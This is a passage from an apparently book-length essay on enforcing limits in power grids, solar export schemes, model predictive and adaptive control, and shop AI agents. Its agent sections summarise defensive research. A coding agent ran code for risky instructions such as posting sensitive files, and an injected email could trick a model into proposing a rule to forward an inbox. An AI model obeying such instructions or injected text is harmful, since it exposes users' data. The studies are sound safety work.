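The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with voltage that was too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth to maintain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Supplying reactive power raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand.

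ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, whose *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) is the official account. In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. At 12:32, the voltage on the 400 kV network was still below 420 kV, within the normal European range.

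Then some large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, so the voltage rose further.

At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. That was equal to about 1.4% of Spain's load, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. The plants behind the transformer had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and triggered protective disconnections at other plants. The grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, it had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and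 it collapsed soon after.

Automatic defences cut off customers, as designed. They were meant mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. Cutting off customers helps with that, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The assumption that failed most clearly was that generators would meet their obligations. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it made its usual daily calculations "always assuming that all groups comply" with them. Several conventional power stations did not. They were supposed to match a required level of reactive power at least 75% of the time, but they fell short and faced no financial penalty. Many plants also had protection settings that differed from the rules, and some disconnected too early or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

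The limit also left too little room. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. A grid at its permitted maximum could therefore already be at the voltage where plants disconnect. In 2003, an unsafe grid looked normal because nobody had calculated what the next failure would do. Doing that calculation for Spain would have required the actual settings and behaviour of hundreds of plants.

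Before the blackout, Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits, and plants had often disconnected as a result, according to EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, reports that the grid operator had also identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

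*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes a way to find such cascades beforehand by checking whether one event would push the voltage at other plants past the settings of their protective relays. In simulations of four standard test grids and a 2,000-node network that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a further trip within the period it examined. It extends the N-1 idea from the loss of one component to the losses that follow. But the method depends on knowing the relay settings, and in Spain many of those were wrong.

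### A limit for each roof, every five minutes

So far the limits have protected shared lines by restricting large generators. Rooftop solar creates the same problem with thousands of small ones. SA Power Networks, which runs South Australia's distribution network, used to let each home export up to 5 kW per phase (most homes have one phase, a single live supply wire). As more panels went up, even that limit became too high for some streets at midday. In late 2025, demand on the state's grid fell to a record low of −263 MW, according to SA Power Networks (2026), meaning small generators were supplying more than all the customers used.

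A fixed export limit has to suit the worst hour of the year, typically on a mild, sunny spring day when panels produce a lot and few people use heating or air conditioning. A dynamic operating envelope replaces it with a limit that the network company recalculates for each home and each short interval. In simplified form, the limit for each participating home is

(reverse capacity + demand of other homes − exports from fixed-limit homes) ÷ number of participating homes.

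Suppose a transformer can pass 100 kW back towards the main grid and 20 homes take part. At noon on a spring day, other homes use 10 kW and older solar systems export 50 kW, so each participant may export (100 + 10 − 50) ÷ 20 = 3 kW. On a hot afternoon, air conditioners raise the other homes' demand to 120 kW, and the older systems export only 20 kW. Each participant may then export 10 kW, whereas a fixed limit would have to stay at 3 kW all year.

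A real calculation also has to keep the voltage within bounds. A home at the far end of a street raises the local voltage more than one beside the transformer does, so equal limits for every home can reduce the total power the street exports. The company has to choose between equal limits and the largest total export.

SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) reports a field trial run with the Victorian network company AusNet from September 2021 to June 2023. In South Australia, customers in congested areas could choose a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW or a flexible one between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase. Every five minutes, SA Power Networks sent a new limit to each flexible customer's inverter, the device that connects the panels to the grid. An inverter that loses contact with the company needs a safe default limit. On average, flexible customers could export 10 kW, or as much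 as their system could produce, 99.4% of the time. In Victoria, participants exported an extra 154.62 MWh in total.

The remaining 0.6% comes to about 53 hours a year, probably among the sunniest. That share will grow if more homes share the same wires. In the example, another 20 participants would cut the spring limit from 3 kW to 1.5 kW and the hot-afternoon limit from 10 kW to 5 kW. During the trial, 36% of customers chose the flexible option. More than 85% chose it after it became a standard offer, so later customers may get worse results than those in the trial.

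### Ten agents and one refund budget

Suppose the online shop grows and runs ten copies of its agent. If one crashes, its work moves to the other nine, much as power moves to the remaining lines when one fails. The owner can apply N-1 directly by making sure nine agents can handle the busiest hour.

A failed line carries no power, but an agent that makes bad decisions may keep running and paying refunds until somebody stops it. Spain's underperforming power stations were closer to this case, since they were connected and running but did not do the job the grid operator's calculations assumed. Moving the agent's work to another copy may not help. If a misleading instruction in the customer's file caused the bad decisions, the second copy will read it too, just as FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled alarm program.

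The owner therefore needs enough headroom to absorb the damage a faulty agent can do before somebody switches it off. Suppose, as before, that the shop can afford to lose $5,000 a day, that no refund exceeds $100, and that the owner takes two hours to notice a problem. An agent that pays 25 wrong refunds an hour can lose up to $5,000 in those two hours. If only one of the ten agents can fail at a time, the owner can cap each at 25 refunds an hour, which allows 250 an hour in total.

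If all ten agents fail together, however, the loss is $50,000. Surviving such a failure requires a shared cap of 25 refunds an hour, an average of 2.5 per agent. This is one tenth of the capacity that N-1 would allow.

Copies of one model are quite likely to fail together. A complaint that tricks one into paying will probably trick the others, and a faulty update from the model's supplier may change all ten overnight. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of each agent's failures have a cause that affects both, they fail together nearly twice a year. Using models from different suppliers would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which the owner would have to test.

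The refund cap can be shared the same way as export capacity. A fixed share of 2.5 refunds an hour would leave some agents idle while others turned away valid claims. Software could instead recalculate the shares every few minutes from the number of claims waiting. It would also need a single ledger that reserves the money before each payment. Otherwise, two agents could both read a balance of $100 and both spend it.

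The shop's software would rely on claims, so dishonest customers could increase an agent's share by filing more of them. The total cap would still hold, but fraudulent claims could use up the money due to honest customers. The solar scheme largely avoids this weakness because the network company can work out its limits from the capacity of its wires and the power flowing through them.

This approach works for money, stock and computing time because the agents' use of them adds up, just as power exported from twenty roofs adds up at a transformer. Many other effects can't be summed this way. For example, one agent may promise a customer next-day delivery while another cancels the order that would have restocked the product. Both actions can be within their limits, and no running total would show the conflict.

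Grid engineers can look for harmful combinations before they happen because they can measure the impedance of each line and calculate where power will flow if one fails. These calculations let investigators test more than 800 failures on the Ohio network. The shop's owner has no comparable equations for how people will adapt when an agent starts offering free returns. Customers may tell their friends, a competitor may match the offer, and the other agents may order stock to meet demand that disappears when the offer ends. In an office, colleagues may start relying on an agent's summaries and stop reading the originals.

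Even in Spain, the physics in the calculation was more dependable than the assumption that companies would meet their obligations. Calculations about a market or an office rest largely on assumptions of that kind. The owner can avoid some of them by capping total refunds at an amount the shop could survive losing even if every refund were wrong. This requires no forecast of anybody's behaviour, but it protects only the refund budget, and a false promise to a customer can cost more than any refund.

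## Putting the limits into the controller's own calculation

A limit that is recorded only in a hazard study has no effect on what the controller does. If engineers left enforcement to alarms and trips, a controller optimizing for profit would keep setting them off. Model predictive control (MPC) includes the limits in its planning, so the controller can back off before it reaches one. Nikolaou suggests in *Model Predictive Controllers* that the 1973 energy crisis made this necessary, because saving energy forced refineries to run close to their limits.

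### One round of the calculation

Suppose an MPC sets the heating of a reactor, and u is the change in heating from its usual setting. The process model gives the temperature in °C and the conversion (the percentage of raw material that reacts) once the reactor has settled:

temperature = 98 + 4u + d

conversion = 90 + 3u

Here d covers whatever the model leaves out, such as unusually warm feed. The controller has to keep the temperature at or below 100 °C and the conversion at or above 91%. The trip acts at a higher temperature.

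Qin and Badgwell's survey and a textbook chapter by Seborg and colleagues (2011), *Model Predictive Control*, describe much the same routine, which the controller repeats every minute or so:

1. Measure. The controller reads the instruments and checks which instruments and valves are working.
2. Estimate. It compares the readings with its predictions. If the model gives 98 °C and the thermometer reads 98.4, it sets d to 0.4 and adds that to every future prediction.
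3. Find the steady target. If higher conversion earns more money, the best setting is u = 0.4, which gives 91.2% conversion and a temperature of exactly 100 °C.
4. Optimise the moves. It calculates a sequence of heating changes that reaches the target without breaking a limit on the way.
5. Apply the first move and discard the rest.

Discarding most of the plan looks wasteful, but the next measurement may show that d has changed, and the old plan would ignore this.

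The estimate in step 2 is crude because it treats d as constant from now on. If the feed keeps getting warmer, every prediction is too low. Qin and Badgwell found that most industrial products nevertheless used this method for stable processes.

### What the controller minimises

In step 4, the controller looks for the moves with the lowest total penalty. For one input and one output, the penalty is

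J = Σ [Q(y − y\*)² + Ts²] + Σ [R(u − u\*)² + S(Δu)²]

The first sum covers the steps over which the controller predicts the output, and the second covers the steps for which it plans moves. The predicted output is y, the input is u, and the stars mark their targets. Δu is the change in the input from one step to the next. Q, T, R and S are weights that engineers choose. The moves must also satisfy

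y_min − s ≤ y ≤ y_max + s, with s ≥ 0

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Δu_min ≤ Δu ≤ Δu_max

The slack variable s is the amount by which the output may exceed its limit at a given step. The controller can increase s, but doing so adds a penalty of Ts² to the quantity it minimizes. This makes the output limit a soft constraint. The limits on the input and its rate of change have no slack, so they are hard constraints, which no plan may break.

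All these limits on the output apply to its predicted value. Seborg and colleagues point out that the real output can break a limit even when the prediction does not, because the model is imperfect. In *Model Predictive Control of a Granulation System Using Soft Output Constraints*, Gatzke and Doyle found a related problem in a simulated plant that sprays powder with liquid to form granules. When they set soft constraints at the true limits on granule size, the plant still broke those limits. The violations shrank only when the constraints were much tighter than the limits.

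### When the limits cannot all hold

Every product in Qin and Badgwell's survey allowed hard limits on the inputs and their rates of change. All but one used soft constraints on outputs when planning moves, and the exception used setpoints to similar effect. Three products offered hard output limits as an option. The vendors supplied this information from 1999 onwards, so individual products may have changed. But the reason for treating inputs and outputs differently still applies. A controller can always keep its own valve settings within range, but a large disturbance can push a temperature past its limit whatever the controller does.

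Suppose d rises to 3 in the example. Keeping the temperature at 100 °C now requires u to be −0.25 or less, while keeping the conversion at 91% requires u to be at least 0.33. If both limits are hard, the calculation has no solution, so the controller has no move to make. This happens once d exceeds about 0.67.

With soft constraints, there is always an answer. If both limits carry the same quadratic penalty, the controller minimises

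(1 + 4u)² + (1 − 3u)²

The first bracket is how far the temperature is above its limit, and the second is how far the conversion is below its own. The minimum is at u = −0.04, where the reactor breaks both limits. Other choices give different results:

| How the controller settles the conflict | u | Temperature (°C) | Conversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties | −0.04 | 100.84 | 89.88 |
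| Equal penalties, temperature in Fahrenheit | −0.16 | 100.35 | 89.51 |
| Temperature penalty 100 times larger | −0.25 | 100.01 | 89.26 |
| Temperature ranked first | −0.25 | 100.00 | 89.25 |

The "equal" penalties in the second row are arbitrary because they depend on the units. A violation of one degree Celsius counts as 1.8 degrees in Fahrenheit, so changing the units changes how hot the reactor gets. Even the hundredfold penalty leaves a small violation, since a quadratic penalty is almost zero for small violations.

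Qin and Badgwell say ranked constraints arose because engineers were dissatisfied with this kind of compromise. A ranked controller first makes the temperature violation as small as possible, which here means zero, and then gets the best conversion it can without increasing the violation. Two products in the survey ranked their hard output limits and dropped the least important ones when the calculation had no solution.

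Somebody has to decide in advance which limits the controller should relax first. Nikolaou notes that finding the limits to relax with the least harm to the controller's objective is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of limits grows. The largest application in the survey had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Gatzke and Doyle suggest putting safety first, then preventing long-term damage to equipment, then profit. Their controller meets as many objectives as it can in that order. If it can't meet the third, it still tries to meet the fourth and fifth, as long as this doesn't interfere with the first two.

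### How a hard limit can destabilise a plant

Hard limits on outputs can cause trouble even when the calculation has a solution. Some processes respond in the wrong direction at first. For example, cold water fed into a boiler can collapse steam bubbles, which lowers the water level before the extra water raises it.

One of Nikolaou's example processes behaves this way. If the controller raises the input by 1 and leaves it there, the output falls by 1 two steps later, then rises to 1 above its original value and stays there. As an equation,

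output now = −(input two steps ago) + 2 × (input three steps ago) + disturbance

Suppose the output is at its limit when a disturbance pushes it 1 unit over. The permanent fix is to lower the input by 1, which puts the output 2 units over for one step and then returns it to the limit.

A hard limit that applies as soon as the input can affect the output rules out that fix. The controller must instead raise the input to 1, which works for one step. To cancel the delayed effect of that increase, it must then raise the input to 3, then 7, then 15. Meanwhile the output stays exactly at its limit, and the operator sees nothing wrong with it. If the input can't go above 15, the output then jumps to 16 above its limit.

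The controller could avoid this by planning further ahead or by allowing a brief violation of the limit. Gatzke and Doyle describe a version of the second approach that does not apply the limit to the first two predicted steps.

Small errors in the model can have a similar effect. In another of Nikolaou's examples, the model leaves out a short delay in the process, and the controller has a hard output limit. After a disturbance of 1.70 units, the output returns to its setpoint, but at 1.75 or more it oscillates further and further away. Without the output limit, the same controller handles disturbances of any size. An engineer who tested this controller only up to 1.70 would conclude that it was stable.

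### Making sure there is still a plan at the next step

A controller that plans only a short way ahead can also obey every limit in its plan and still reach a point where it can't avoid breaking one. For example, a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres a second needs 2 metres to stop if it can slow down by 1 metre a second every second. The robot plans one second ahead, and a wall is 2.5 metres away. If it keeps its speed, it will be half a metre from the wall after one second, which breaks no limit. But it will still need 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even with full braking.

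MPC designers can prevent this by requiring each plan to end in a terminal set, a kind of safe set in which some permitted action can always keep the system. For the robot, it consists of the states with enough room to stop:

distance to the wall ≥ speed² ÷ 2

Now the robot has to slow down by at least 0.7 metres a second during the first second. It then has 0.85 metres left and needs slightly less than that to stop.

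With this condition, a controller that has a permitted plan now will also have one at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why. After the first move, the controller can keep the rest of the old plan and add a step at the end, in this case more braking. The terminal set guarantees that the extra step is permitted. The controller may find a better plan when it recalculates, but it always has this one available.

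Nikolaou uses the same construction to prove stability for plans that end exactly at the target. Removing the step already taken lowers the old plan's objective value by that step's contribution. The new plan's value can't be higher than this, so the value falls each round until the system settles.

The guarantee requires an exact model, fixed limits and a correct terminal set. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), the terminal set is usually extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems. Engineers often use an approximate set and soften the terminal condition. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that this lets the controller find a move but removes the safety guarantee.

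A wrong terminal set may be worse than none. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) reports a vehicle simulation in which the controller never ran out of permitted plans when the terminal set allowed for changes in the vehicle's parameters. It ran out in six cases with a set that ignored these changes and in three with no terminal set. The numbers are small, but they show that a terminal condition can't make up for a poor model.

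### Hard limits on tool calls, soft limits on outcomes

The shop's software can always enforce the $100 cap on refunds, just as an MPC can always keep a valve setting within its range. A limit on outcomes, such as paying every valid claim within a day, is more like the limit on conversion, which can't always be met. With a cap of five refunds an hour, the agent can pay 120 a day. If 150 valid claims arrive, at least 30 customers will have to wait.

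If the owner gives the agent both rules without ranking them, the language model determines the compromise. It may break both rules a little, as happened with the equal penalties, for example by promising refunds it can't pay. The owner could instead rank the cap first and have the software call a person when the queue grows too long.

The software can always refuse a call, but refusing one partway through a sequence can do harm. Suppose the agent cancels an order and then reaches the refund cap. The agent broke no rule, but the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The shop needs something like the robot's terminal condition, so that the agent never starts a sequence it may be unable to finish. For example, the software could reserve the refund before it lets the agent cancel the order.

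### Prompts, training and permission rules

The simplest way to give an agent a limit is to write it in the prompt, the text that instructs the language model. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, advise against relying on this for safety. They draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois where agents help run instruments. The model may misread or misapply a limit in the prompt, so they would treat the agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller".

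Du and colleagues want limits on motor travel, speed, exposure and command rate built into the equipment's firmware or control software where possible, and otherwise into the tools' code. A request outside those limits should fail before it reaches the hardware. They also suggest a separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read only selected channels and write only to those its task requires, and no change to the agent's code can widen that access.

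One of Du and colleagues' tool servers enforces such a limit without the agent's cooperation. Commands that change a device have to use the same single slot as a running experiment, so the control system refuses them until the experiment ends. They acknowledge that the slot can't block commands that arrive by another route, such as an operator moving a motor by hand. They also acknowledge that the server carries out commands immediately when no experiment is running, so the program that runs the agent has to ask for any human approval. The recommendations make engineering sense, but they don't measure how often agents disobey prompts or how many accidents the barriers prevent.

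Developers can also train a language model with penalties that make certain actions less likely. This resembles a soft constraint, except that nobody can look up the weight on a particular limit. The penalties do not prevent the model from taking a penalised action.

A model's own restraint can be uneven. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent ran no code for the instructions to delete sensitive files, presumably because of its training. But it ran code for 14 of the 30 instructions to post sensitive files online and 26 of the 30 to fetch material from a risky website.

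AgentSpec enforces limits outside the model through rules with three parts. The trigger is an event, such as a bank transfer. The check tests a condition, such as whether the recipient is outside the family. The response is what the software does if the condition is met, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user, start a different action or have the language model reconsider.

The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the coding agent tried to run. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. Most of the unflagged programs were in two categories where the agent had not written the flaw it was instructed to write, so the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs. For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped it from completing any hazardous tasks in all ten categories tested.

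Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are probably better than a user would get with unfamiliar hazards. Rules that a language model wrote from examples caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The model is therefore useful for drafting rules, but a person would still need to look for risks the rules missed.

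*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with stricter permissions and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. To save users from writing rules for each task, a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. If the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice, the first rules allow only a search for that email.

The email may reveal that the agent also needs to read other messages and post a summary. The language model then proposes new rules, and a logic solver compares them with the old ones. If the new rules allow no additional calls, they take effect at once. If they allow any, somebody or something has to approve them first. An attacker's text in an email might trick the language model into proposing a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox to a stranger, but that rule can't take effect without approval.

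Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, with GPT-4o running the agent and drafting the rules. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every request for wider permissions, so a careful user might do better. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo required approval, few enough that a person might read the requests.

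Progent can't stop harm an agent does with permitted calls, such as choosing a worse product because a seller has manipulated the description. It also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write.

### What an outside rule costs

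Permission rules stop an action after the agent has chosen it. This resembles a cruder way of handling limits than most MPC products use. Qin and Badgwell's survey describes one product that calculates its moves as if there were no limits, then cuts back any that exceed them. This keeps the valves within range, but the moves may no longer work well together, and the loss of performance is hard to predict.

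An agent can lose performance in the same way. If it plans to settle a complaint with a $150 refund and the software blocks the payment, it may offer $100 when a replacement would have pleased the customer more. In the AgentSpec tests, the robot completed 58.6% of safe household tasks without the rules and 54.3% with them.

Stating the limits in the prompt is therefore still worthwhile. An agent that knows about the $100 cap can plan around it, and the software still enforces the cap if the agent ignores it. When Progent blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

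### Permitted steps that add up

An agent can obey a rule at every step and still cause the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the shop lets its agent change a price by no more than 5% at a time. After 14 cuts of 5%, a $100 product costs less than $49. MPC avoids this with separate limits on each change, Δu, and on the input, u. The shop also needs both a limit on each change and a minimum price for each product.

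Refunds need a limit on their daily total as well as on the size of each refund. AgentSpec's checks can take into account the steps an agent has already taken in a task, so a rule could count its refunds. Progent's rules compare the details of a call with fixed values, so the payment system would have to keep the total. The payment system would also have to keep it with AgentSpec if the agent could reset the count by starting a new task.

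In other cases, the harm depends on the order of the steps. Nikolaou describes a simulated reactor that recovers from 25 hours at half its normal flow, and from 25 hours at one and a half times its normal flow. If the higher flow directly follows the lower one, the reactor does not return to its steady state. Both flows are within the permitted range, so a limit on flow alone can't prevent this. The controller has to keep track of the reactor's condition, which depends on what happened earlier.

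A shop can track its prices and refunds much more easily than the effects of what its agent tells people. One caller might ask when a customer's parcel will arrive, another might ask for the delivery address, and a third might ask whether the customer has requested a delivery date after a holiday. Each answer might pass a rule written for a single message, but a burglar who had all three would know which house will be empty and when.

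## Limiting what a controller may learn while it runs

A controller's process model goes out of date as catalysts age, pipes foul and raw materials vary. The reactor model in the MPC example is temperature = 98 + 4u, where u is the change in heating. Each extra unit of heating adds 4 degrees, a number called the gain. If the true gain rises to 6 while the model still uses 4, every change in heating has 1.5 times the planned effect.

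An adaptive controller keeps re-estimating numbers like this gain, which puts a second feedback loop around the first. The estimates determine the controller's next moves, which in turn determine what data the estimator gets.

### Forgetting without learning

One common estimator is recursive least squares with forgetting. At each step it compares the measured temperature with the predicted one and changes the estimated gain in proportion to the error. The size of the correction depends on P, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

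K = P × u ÷ (0.98 + P × u²)

new gain = old gain + K × (measured temperature − predicted temperature)

new P = P × (1 − K × u) ÷ 0.98

The factor of 0.98 makes the estimator discount old data by 2% per step so that it can follow a changing gain. If the heating keeps moving up and down by one unit, the effects of new data and forgetting balance at P = 0.02, and each correction is then 2% of the error.

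Now suppose the plant runs so smoothly that the heating stays at its usual setting, u = 0, for 200 steps. The temperature readings contain no information about the gain, so the estimate stays at 4. But the forgetting continues, and P grows at every step:

(1 ÷ 0.98)²⁰⁰ ≈ 57

P is now 1.14. When the controller next raises the heating by one unit, the correction is 54% of the error. If cold feed arrives at the same moment and lowers the temperature by 6 °C, the estimator treats the whole shortfall as an error in the gain and lowers its estimate from 4 to about 0.8. To warm the reactor by 2 °C, the controller then adds 2.6 units of heating instead of 0.5, and the temperature rises by about 10 °C. With varied data, the same cold feed would have lowered the estimate only to 3.88.

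The violent moves finally give the estimator good data, so the gain recovers, the plant settles and the forgetting starts to build up again. Engineers call these outbreaks bursting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) summarizes the theory in four results. Estimates converge on the true values if the inputs vary persistently. If the inputs vary enough relative to the disturbances, the system is also robust. With too little variation, the estimates stay wrong, and disturbances can then produce large bursts of error.

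Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, includes bursting among the failures that researchers had to explain and fix before engineers could trust adaptive control. Bursting is hard to eliminate by tuning. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, derived a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimators when the data don't vary enough. The better a controller holds a plant steady, the less the data vary.

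### Control that improves until it fails

A model also leaves things out, usually the fastest parts of the plant's response. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, built a small simulated example to find out what adaptive controllers of the day would do about this. In engineers' notation, where s represents a rate of change, the plant is

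2 ÷ (s + 1) × 229 ÷ (s² + 30s + 229)

The controller's design accounts for the first factor, a slow and simple response, but ignores the second, a fast lag. The controller feeds the output back, multiplied by a feedback gain k that it adjusts as it runs. If the first factor were the whole plant, any positive k would be stable. With the second factor included, the loop becomes unstable once k, which started at 0.65 in the simulations, passes about 17.

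In one test the output should be zero, but a constant disturbance of 3 acts on it. The adaptation rule raises the gain k at a rate equal to the square of the error. The square is never negative and no value of k removes the error completely, so k keeps rising. The error settles at about 1.3 at the starting gain and is below 0.1 by the time k reaches 17. Anyone who watched only the output would see control improving until the loop became unstable.

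A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance left in the output, so a disturbance one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability.

Fast signals cause a different failure. At about two and a half cycles a second, the example plant responds half a cycle late, so corrections push the output the wrong way. When the commanded output contained a wave at that frequency, the loop became unstable, even though the controller's parameters were still well inside the stable range given by a standard linear analysis. The loop stayed stable with a slightly larger wave at half the frequency. Faster adaptation increases the danger, because rapid changes in k put fast components into the control signal even when the command has none.

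The paper concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive control algorithms with confidence. Anderson describes it as an attempt to disqualify adaptive control altogether. It did not do so, but it forced later designers to account explicitly for disturbances and for dynamics missing from their models.

### The X-15 crash

By then an adaptive controller had already played a part in a fatal accident involving the X-15, a rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. The plane's response to the controls varied greatly with speed and altitude, so one of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain its rule in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The controller lowered its gains when it detected oscillations at around half a cycle a second in its own output, and otherwise raised them. This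 kept the gains as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance during the climb slightly degraded Major Michael Adams's control of the aircraft. Its heading drifted, and after a peak altitude of 266,000 feet it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down in a steep dive. As the air thickened, the adaptive system set off an oscillation, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. The oscillation prevented any further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

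The adaptive controller did not cause the initial problem, but it removed the last chance of recovery. Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the sequence in a simulation by cutting the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%. The MH-96 could adjust its gains, but no adjustment it made was adequate because the damaged aircraft behaved too differently from the one the controller's designers had assumed. The simulation did not reproduce the real aircraft's excessive wing rocking during a planned manoeuvre or its recovery from the spin.

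A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same simulated fault. Dydek and colleagues infer that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller, but one fault is weak support for that conclusion, particularly since they had designed the controller to handle faults of that kind. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Their review also examines how the pilot and the automatic systems interacted, so the crash is weak evidence against adaptation in itself.

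### Ways to restrain an estimator

The example from Rohrs and colleagues is simple enough to show how each usual remedy would affect the slow drift in k.

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is small enough that ordinary disturbances could explain it. With a dead zone of 1.5, the gain would stop changing almost at once, because the error soon settles at 1.3. The engineer has to know in advance how large the disturbances will be, and adaptation will never reduce an error that lies inside the zone.

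Leakage constantly pulls the parameter back towards a trusted value. Suppose k rises at the rate

error² − 0.1 × (k − 0.65)

It then settles at about 2.8, well below 17. But the same pull moves a correct estimate away from the true value whenever the plant really has changed. Bursts can also still occur with leakage. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* lists a study of bursting in systems that have it.

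Projection puts a hard bound on the parameter. If the engineer caps k at 10, the gain stays at 10, where the loop is stable, however long the estimator would otherwise keep raising it. Choosing the cap takes some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out, though a rough figure is enough. The bound doesn't prevent every instability, because the wave in the command made the loop unstable while the parameters were still in the stable range. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness against missing dynamics. Their proof covers linear plants that do not change over time and whose whole state the controller can measure.

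Deliberate test signals instead supply the missing information. In the heating example, moving the heating up and down by half a unit would hold P at 0.08, so the cold feed would cause a correction of less than 8% instead of 54%. It would also swing the temperature by 2 °C either way, so the plant would have to run 2 °C further from its limit. Moves of a tenth of a unit would hardly disturb the plant, but they would be too small to stop P from growing to 1.14 and beyond.

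Engineers can also avoid live estimation by using gain scheduling. They divide the operating range into regions, fit and test a set of controller parameters for each, and let the controller switch between sets. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues describe a paper machine that makes many grades of paper in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*. Engineers group the grades by weight, and the controller loads the model and tuning for a group when production moves to it. Switching smoothly takes care, and the schedule covers only conditions that engineers thought to test. The X-15's engineers liked the MH-96 partly because it needed no such schedule.

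### Learning in planned tests

Most chemical plants don't need a controller that learns continuously because, as Forbes and colleagues point out, chemical processes seldom change quickly. Apart from the constant correction at each step, an MPC's model usually stays fixed until engineers run a new test.

In the tests that Qin and Badgwell describe, engineers step each input 8 to 15 times and monitor the plant around the clock for as long as 5 to 15 days. Nobody may retune the basic loops during the test. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation, but they may not move several inputs in a coordinated way, because the analysis could not then separate each input's effect.

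Newer software runs the test while the MPC stays in control, using test moves meant to keep every variable within its limits. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, one such test moved seven inputs at once and took about four days, much less time than the original test. The software estimates new models and grades them from 1 to 5, and at least one supplier lets engineers set bounds on the model parameters beforehand. The software can also load the new models into the running controller automatically.

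Even so, Forbes and colleagues want an engineer to compare the new model with the old one and find out what changed in the plant. If the estimated gain has doubled, the cause might be a new catalyst or a faulty thermometer, and only the catalyst would justify a new model. This review is also a bottleneck because skilled engineers are scarce. In a survey that Forbes and colleagues cite, a third of Japanese MPC users said that dealing with deteriorating performance was a major problem.

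Some controllers also contain a neural network, which engineers train in advance. If the plant moves outside the range of the training data, a common type of network predicts that further moves will have less and less effect, approaching zero. A controller that relied on this prediction might make enormous moves, or none.

Qin and Badgwell describe how one product, Aspen Target, handled this. Its prediction is the sum of a linear model and a neural network's correction. While the controller runs, the software calculates a model confidence index, which indicates whether the network's prediction is reliable. As confidence drops, the software gradually fades out the correction until only the linear model remains. In simplified form,

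prediction = linear model + c × network correction

where c falls from 1 to 0. The linear model may also be wrong out there, but engineers can read its gains and know which way it will move each valve. A rival product, Process Perfecter, placed bounds on the gains of its network instead.

### Reinforcement learning and the fixed recipe

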